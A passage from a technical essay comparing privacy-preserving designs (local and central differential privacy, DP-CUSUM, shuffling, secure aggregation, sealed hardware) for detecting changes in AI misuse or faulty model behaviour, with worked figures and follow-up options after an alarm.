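The people who report are rarely a random sample. RAPPOR collected data from Chrome users who had opted in, and Microsoft's deployment began with Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test early versions. People with old software may not have the reporting program at all. Requests sent through an API bypass the provider's app, so they produce no reports unless the outside developer installs the reporting program. Reporting can also stop by accident. Over six months of experiments, Tang and colleagues several times saw the opt-in boxes on their Macs become unchecked, for reasons they could not find.

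A change in who reports can look exactly like a change in behavior. Suppose a provider has two products, a general chat app and a coding tool, and an update turns on reporting for many more users of the coding tool:

| | Flag rate, before and after | Share of reports before | Share of reports after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 0.05% | 90% | 70% |
| Coding tool | 0.55% | 10% | 30% |
| All reports | | 0.10% flagged | 0.20% flagged |

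No user's behavior has changed, but the overall rate has doubled. The received bits have the same distribution as they would after a real doubling, so no test on the pooled bits can distinguish the two cases. Collecting more reports would only make the provider more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The symptom appears in the number of reports rather than in their contents. The provider's servers record how many conversations each product handled, so the provider can track the fraction that produced a report. No noise affects this fraction, and a sudden jump for the coding tool would point to the real cause.

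The provider can correct the rate by estimating it separately for each product and combining the results with fixed weights, here 90% and 10%. The weighted rate stays at 0.1% after the update. At ε = 1, the correction requires about 19% more reports for the same precision, because the chat app still has 90% of the weight but supplies only 70% of the reports. The same method works for software versions, countries or any other information about a report that is already available to the server.

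Weighting can't help when the decision to report depends on the private bit. Suppose misuse doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 flagged conversations a day, but half the people responsible switch reporting off. The monitor still receives about 1,000 true flags a day and shows no change. The fraction of conversations with a report falls by only 0.1 percentage points, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Without outside data on the people who don't report, the provider can draw conclusions only about those who do.

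Privacy caps create gaps that are harder to notice. In Joseph and colleagues' method, a device that has used up its privacy budget keeps sending random answers, so the number of reports looks normal while the signal weakens. If half of the devices have run out, a shift appears half as large, and detecting a rare shift takes about four times as many reports. Joseph and colleagues suggest adding a private estimate of how many users still have budget left.

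### False reports

Dishonest reports distort the aggregate more as ε shrinks, because the analyst has to scale up the received shares more to undo the noise. User reports are also least informative about users who do not want to be counted.

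## Choosing between noise on the device and noise after aggregation

The provider in the earlier example receives a million reports a day at a flag rate of 0.1%, so its daily count is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 32 from chance alone. Under central privacy at ε = 1, a trusted party sums the true bits and adds a single Laplace draw to the total. The draw has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the overall standard deviation remains about 32. Under local privacy at the same ε, the estimated count has a standard deviation of about 960, nearly as large as the count itself.

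One person can change the total by at most 1, so under central privacy the noise added to the total only has to hide a change of 1, however many people report. Under local privacy, each device adds noise to its own bit before sending it, so every report contains a separate error. These errors partly cancel, but their sum still grows with the square root of the number of reports. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (2018) states that the error in a count of n bits is of order 1/ε under central privacy and at least of order √n/ε under local privacy.

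The drawback of the central design is that a million true bits have to be held either by the provider, which users then have to trust, or by a sealed system that the provider runs but cannot look into.

### Change detection with a trusted party

Cummings and colleagues built the first change detectors for this setting. To estimate when a change occurred in a stored record, the trusted party computes the GLRT total for every candidate time, adds a separate Laplace draw to each total, and publishes only the time with the highest result. The draws have scale A/ε, where A is the gap between the highest and lowest scores a single report can have, because replacing one report cannot move any total by more than A. If the share of ones among the true bits rises from 10% to 40%, A is 1.79.

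Their accuracy bound is the larger of two terms, only one of which contains ε. In the 10%-to-40% example, with a 5% error probability, the term without ε gives a tolerance of 3,040 reports, and the other gives 183 at ε = 1. The privacy noise therefore affects the bound only when ε is below about 0.06. The same paper's bound for the test without noise is about 670 reports, but the gap between 670 and 3,040 is a poor measure of privacy's effect, since it remains even as ε grows and the noise vanishes. The term with ε grows as 1/ε, whereas the tolerance under local privacy grows as 1/ε².

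For live data, the 2018 method keeps a sliding window of recent observations. It adds noise to the window's highest total and compares the result with a noisy threshold. When the noisy total passes the threshold, the method runs its offline version on the window to find when the change happened. Berrett and Yu note that a 2021 paper by Zhang, Krehbiel and colleagues extended this approach to streams with several changes.

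#### DP-CUSUM

Liyan Xie and Ruizhi Zhang's DP-CUSUM, from *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, drops the window. The trusted party runs ordinary CUSUM on the true data and raises an alarm when

score + fresh noise ≥ threshold + fixed noise.

The noise on the score and the noise on the threshold are both Laplace with scale 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the gap between scores that Cummings and colleagues call A. The party draws new score noise for every report but draws the threshold noise only once. It publishes only the time of the alarm.

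The privacy proof relies on the fact that replacing one observation changes the CUSUM score by at most Δ at any later time, because both versions of the score receive the same additions afterward and the reset at zero never widens the gap between them. The single noise draw added to the threshold then covers all the comparisons that did not raise an alarm, so the guarantee for a report stays at ε even if the monitor runs for years.

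For long run lengths, the delay is at most about

log γ / (h · KL divergence), where h is the smaller of ε/(2Δ) and 1.

When ε is at least 2Δ, this bound equals the delay of CUSUM without privacy. For smaller ε, it grows as 1/ε, and it is not known whether any method could do better. In the 10%-to-40% example, 2Δ is about 3.6, so at ε = 1 the bound is 3.6 times the delay without noise, compared with 7.4 times for local privacy. For a flag rate that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, Δ is 0.69, because a single bit can change the likelihood ratio by at most a factor of two. At ε = 1, the bound is then 1.4 times the delay without noise, or about 71,000 reports, whereas the local monitor with the simple threshold needed 36 million.

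That figure describes the limit of very long run lengths, and the full theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for a rare signal. Its bound includes a second term, which comes to about 2.4 million reports here. This term is almost certainly far too pessimistic. The noise on the score has a standard deviation of about 2, which is as much evidence as 5,000 reports provide after the change, so it seems unlikely to delay the alarm by millions of reports. But a builder can't rely on the theorem to choose a design and would have to run simulations.

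In a cruder central design that is easier to analyze, the trusted party publishes a noisy count of flags every hour, and the provider runs CUSUM on those counts. Each report enters only one count, so the whole series protects each report with ε = 1. With a million reports a day, the hourly count averages about 42 flags with a variance of 42. The noise adds 2 to the variance, so the monitor needs about 5% more data than it would without privacy. It would typically detect the doubling by the second or third hourly count. Even at ε = 0.1, a monitor using noisy daily counts would need only about 20% more data.

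#### What the simulations show

Xie and Zhang simulated shifts in the mean of a Laplace distribution with standard scale, averaging over 10,000 runs. For a shift from 0 to 0.2, where the threshold 2Δ is 0.8, the detection delays at ε = 0.8 and ε = 1 were close to those of ordinary CUSUM. For a shift from 0 to 0.5, where 2Δ is 2, the delay at ε = 2 matched that of ordinary CUSUM. Smaller values of ε gave longer delays, especially at long run lengths.

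DP-CUSUM also had much shorter delays than the 2018 method with a window of 700. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2018 method uses half of its ε to estimate when the change happened, which DP-CUSUM doesn't do.

For bell-curve data, a single observation can have an arbitrarily large score, so no finite amount of noise is enough to guarantee privacy. Xie and Zhang therefore weaken the guarantee, allowing it to fail with probability δ, which they set to 0.1 in the simulations. They also limit it to observations that come from the expected distributions, so it does not cover a user whose data fit neither distribution. One-bit reports avoid the problem because they have only two possible scores.

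Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, found a better solution by capping the scores, which loses some evidence but restores the full guarantee. Their method runs a separate CUSUM on each of K streams, adds up the scores and compares the noisy sum with a noisy threshold. The noise does not grow with K, because each observation belongs to only one stream. In simulations with five streams, the delays at ε = 0.2 and 0.4 were moderately longer than without privacy. In a test on traffic from nine household devices, with ε = 1, the alarm came shortly after an attack began, though the paper plots only that one attack.

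A provider could treat its regions as streams, but the guaranteed threshold rises with the number of streams, K. Suppose ten regions each send 100,000 reports a day, and the provider wants to detect a doubling from 0.1% with one false alarm a year. The summed monitor needs a threshold of about 75, while a separate private monitor in each region needs about 43. By these bounds, summing the scores is worthwhile only if the change reaches at least two regions.

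### When local privacy nearly keeps up

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Yadav and colleagues compare their local methods with the central method for dating a change. They ran every method at ε = 1 on records of 2,000 observations. On Poisson counts whose rate rises from 1 to 4 or 8, the binary mechanism performed about as well as the central method. They warn that the two forms of privacy are too different to compare directly. Still, the result seems to contradict the count at the start of this section, where local noise was hundreds of times larger than central noise.

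This happens because the central method must add enough noise to cover the most extreme observation possible. In the Poisson example, a count of 10 scores 13.9 more than a count of 0, so every candidate's total receives noise of scale 13.9, while an ordinary report contributes only about 1.6 to 2.5 of evidence. By a rough calculation, the tolerance for a 5% error is about 25 reports for both methods. The binary mechanism also benefits from reducing each count to one bit before adding noise. The central method could do the same, which would cut its tolerance roughly in half.

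The paper reports no such tie for single bits. In the 10%-to-40% example, the random-walk approximation gives the local method a tolerance of about 130 reports, while the central method's should be a few dozen. The gap is much larger for a rare signal. When a flag rate doubles from 0.1%, the central noise has scale 0.69 and the tolerance stays in the tens of thousands of reports, while the local method needs about 10 million. The two methods tied in the Poisson experiment because the signal was common, the change was large, and the central method was inefficient for that kind of data.

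### What companies use to study AI usage

Several companies have described systems that summarize how people use AI, and they put the trust in different places.

Anthropic's Clio (2024) has a language model summarize conversations, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts descriptions of groups above a minimum size. It has no formal privacy guarantee. Urania, which Google researchers presented in 2025, does a similar job with central differential privacy. It clusters the conversations privately, uses noisy counts to choose keywords for each cluster, and has a language model write the description from the keywords instead of the conversations. Both methods require a system the company controls to process the raw text.

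Google has also deployed a system meant to make that processing visible to outsiders. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how it uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are sealed hardware that processes data its operator cannot read and can prove which code it runs. It works as follows:

1. The device encrypts its data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process them and the privacy settings those programs must use.
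2. A key service, itself in a TEE, gives the decryption key only to programs on that list.
3. Inside a TEE, a language model reads each upload separately and answers a question about it, such as what topic it covers.
4. Another program adds up the answers, adds noise and releases only the noisy totals.

The device uploads data only if the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log. Anyone can compare the log with the published source code, so Google cannot secretly substitute a different program.

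The first use Google has described in detail is in its Recorder app, where a small Gemma model sorts opted-in users' transcripts by topic. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) mentions "is the user frustrated?" as another question the model could answer. That is close to the signal someone monitoring for faulty model behavior would want, and a CUSUM could use the noisy daily totals directly.

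The two Google documents differ on what the guarantee covers. Lagzdin and Ramage report ε = 1 per user. According to Cheu and colleagues, the system currently protects each upload separately, and a customer who wants protection per user per week has to schedule uploads accordingly. The two statements agree only if each user contributes one upload to a given result. A user with ten uploads in the same result could have a combined ε of 10. A planned version will group uploads by user and period inside the TEE.

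Users also have to trust that the chip maker does not collude with Google, and the design does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the timing of programs or the sizes of encrypted files. The noise does protect against an operator who fabricates uploads. Without noise, if a system published a total whenever at least 100 devices contributed, an operator could submit 99 invented uploads alongside one real one, then subtract the invented ones from the total to recover the real answer.

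Apple adds noise on the device. Its 2025 method for generative features searches for popular terms, a task much better suited to local privacy than searching for rare ones. None of these four systems detects changes in misuse under local differential privacy.

### Shuffling and secure aggregation

Two other designs approach the accuracy of central privacy without giving any one party the true bits.

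In the first, a shuffler sits between the devices and the provider. It strips identifiers from a batch of randomized reports and forwards them in random order. The provider can no longer connect a report to a person, so other users' noise helps hide each user's data, in addition to the user's own noise. Randomized response at ε = 1 is equivalent to replacing 54% of the bits with coin tosses. In a batch of a million bits, about 540,000 are unrelated to the users' data, which makes any one user's true bit hard to detect.

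*The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (2019) proves that shuffling reports strengthens the privacy of every locally private mechanism, with an overall ε that shrinks as 1/√n for n reports. *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020) improves the bound for devices that add little noise. The overall guarantee is slightly weaker in form because it allows a small probability δ of exceeding the limit. With a million reports and δ set to one in 100 million, the 2020 theorem turns a local ε of 1 into an overall ε of about 0.027.

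A builder can instead use this gain to add less noise on each device. To reach an overall ε of 1 for the same batch, the devices can use a local ε of about 7.7, which means flipping one bit in 2,200. The provider then receives about 450 false 1s along with the 1,000 true ones, and the standard deviation of the estimated count is 38 instead of 960. Newer work such as *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) calculates the gain more precisely, so the devices could probably use a slightly higher local ε.

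Shuffling destroys the order of the reports within a batch, so a monitor using daily batches can date a change only to the day. Hourly batches are smaller and hide each user less well, so with a million reports a day the local ε has to fall to about 4.5. The monitor then needs roughly 12 times as many reports as it would without noise, compared with 1.5 times for daily batches. Shuffling each region or product separately also makes the batches smaller, so it increases the number of reports needed in the same way.

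The second design, secure aggregation, uses cryptography to reveal only a total. In the simplest version, a device splits its bit into two random-looking numbers that add up to it and sends one to each of two servers. Neither number reveals the bit on its own. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the two sums add up to the count. The devices can also add small amounts of noise that combine into the central amount. With a million devices, each adds noise with a variance of two millionths. If the designer expects only half of them to do so honestly, doubling each device's variance raises the standard deviation of the total noise only from 1.4 to 2.

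*Differentially Private Summation with Multi-Message Shuffling* (Balle, Bell and colleagues, 2019) combines the two ideas. Each device splits its number into several pieces and sends them all through a shuffler, so that only the total can be recovered. The error matches that of central privacy and does not grow with n, the number of users. Each device sends a number of messages proportional to log n, whereas an earlier protocol needed about ε√n one-bit messages per device, or on the order of a thousand for a million users.

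For a million reports at a rate of 0.1%, with an overall ε of 1, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Noise added for privacy | Standard deviation of the count | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, provider holds the data | 1.4 | 32 | The provider |
| Central, inside a TEE | 1.4 | 32 | The chip maker and the published code |
| Secure aggregation | 1.4 to 2 | 32 | That the servers do not collude |
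| Shuffling, daily batch | 21 | 38 | That the shuffler does not collude with the provider |
| Local | 960 | 960 | Their own device |

The designs also fail differently. If the two servers of an aggregation scheme collude, they can reconstruct every bit almost exactly. If a shuffler reveals who sent what, users still have their local noise, but at a local ε of 7.7 it gives little protection. An observer who saw that a device sent a 1, and had put the probability that the user's true bit was 1 at 0.1%, would raise it to about 69%. With purely local noise at ε = 1, no other party's failure can weaken the protection.

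### The case for noise on the device, and the case against

Local privacy limits what a provider can reveal, whatever its intentions and even if its owner or policy changes. An intruder who copies the database, or a court that orders the provider to hand it over, gets only noisy bits. A provider using the central design can reduce its exposure by deleting the true bits after each hourly count, but users can't check that it does so, and a court could order it to keep the bits.

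This benefit exists only if the provider has no better copy of the same information. Most AI models run on the provider's servers, which have to process the conversation to answer it. If the provider also stores the conversations, an intruder or a court can obtain them directly, and adding noise to a one-bit summary protects almost nothing. The case for local noise is much stronger when the model runs on the user's device or the provider does not retain conversations. Recorder and Apple's system both deal with data on people's phones.

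The provider usually writes the program that adds the noise on the device, so "no trusted party" is also an overstatement. Checking that program can mean decompiling it, as Tang and colleagues did with Apple's. Google's public log does more to make code on a server checkable than most local systems do for code on a phone.

The main argument against local privacy is that it requires many more reports to detect changes in rare signals. At ε = 1 and a base rate of 0.1%, detecting a small shift takes 923 times as many reports as it would without noise on the device. Raising ε to about 7 removes most of that increase, but also most of the user's protection. Shuffling reaches the same accuracy with an overall ε of 1, but requires trusting one more party.

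A local monitor also has to do the classification on the device. Cheu and colleagues point out that models small enough to run there are less capable and can slow the device down. The lower capability is a serious handicap because a local monitor needs many more reports to make up for missed cases. A TEE can run a larger model, and analysts can change the question without updating the software on every phone.

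These objections matter less for a provider with tens of millions of reports a day and a common signal, such as whether the user seemed dissatisfied. The delay is tolerable, and the provider doesn't have to build and defend a sealed system. For rare misuse, a provider that can persuade users to trust a TEE or independent servers would get an alarm within hours instead of weeks.

### Following up after an alarm

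An alarm shows the provider only that a rate has changed. In the 2025 incident at Anthropic, engineers needed to see the faulty exchanges to find the bugs. The designs differ most in what they allow engineers to do after an alarm.

| Design | Ask a new question about the same conversations | Read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Central, provider holds the data | Yes, by spending more ε | Yes, if its rules allow it |
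| Central, inside a TEE | Only for uploads that still have permitted uses | No |
| Secure aggregation or shuffling | Only if devices kept the conversations | No |
| Local | Only if devices kept the conversations | No |

A provider that holds the conversations can open the flagged ones, identify the accounts behind them and ban those accounts. Differential privacy does not cover these actions, so a provider that announces an ε for its monitor should also say who may look at the conversations and when.

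With purely local reports, the investigator can date the change and split the reports by product, country or software version, which may be enough to trace a faulty release. The investigator can't use them to identify the people responsible for misuse. Of the 269,400 users whose devices sent a 1 on an ordinary day, only about 730 were truly flagged, so treating each 1 as a lead would mean investigating hundreds of innocent people for every real case. To learn more, the provider has to send the devices a new question, ask users to volunteer examples, or try to reproduce the problem itself.

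Google's TEE system falls in between. An investigator can never read an upload, but the policy attached to it does not set the question the language model answers. A team that saw a rise in frustrated users could have the model sort their complaints by type. However, the policy limits how often an upload may contribute to a result. In the example Cheu and colleagues give, the limit is one, so data already used in the daily count are no longer available. The encryption keys also expire after a set time.

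A provider could prepare for this by holding back half of each day's uploads for follow-up questions. With half the data, the monitor would take about twice as long to raise an alarm. At a million uploads a day, detecting the doubling from 0.1% would take about two and a half hours instead of 73 minutes, plus the wait for the next noisy count. Under local privacy at ε = 1, holding back half the reports would lengthen the delay from 36 days to about 72, and those reports would contain only the same noisy bit.
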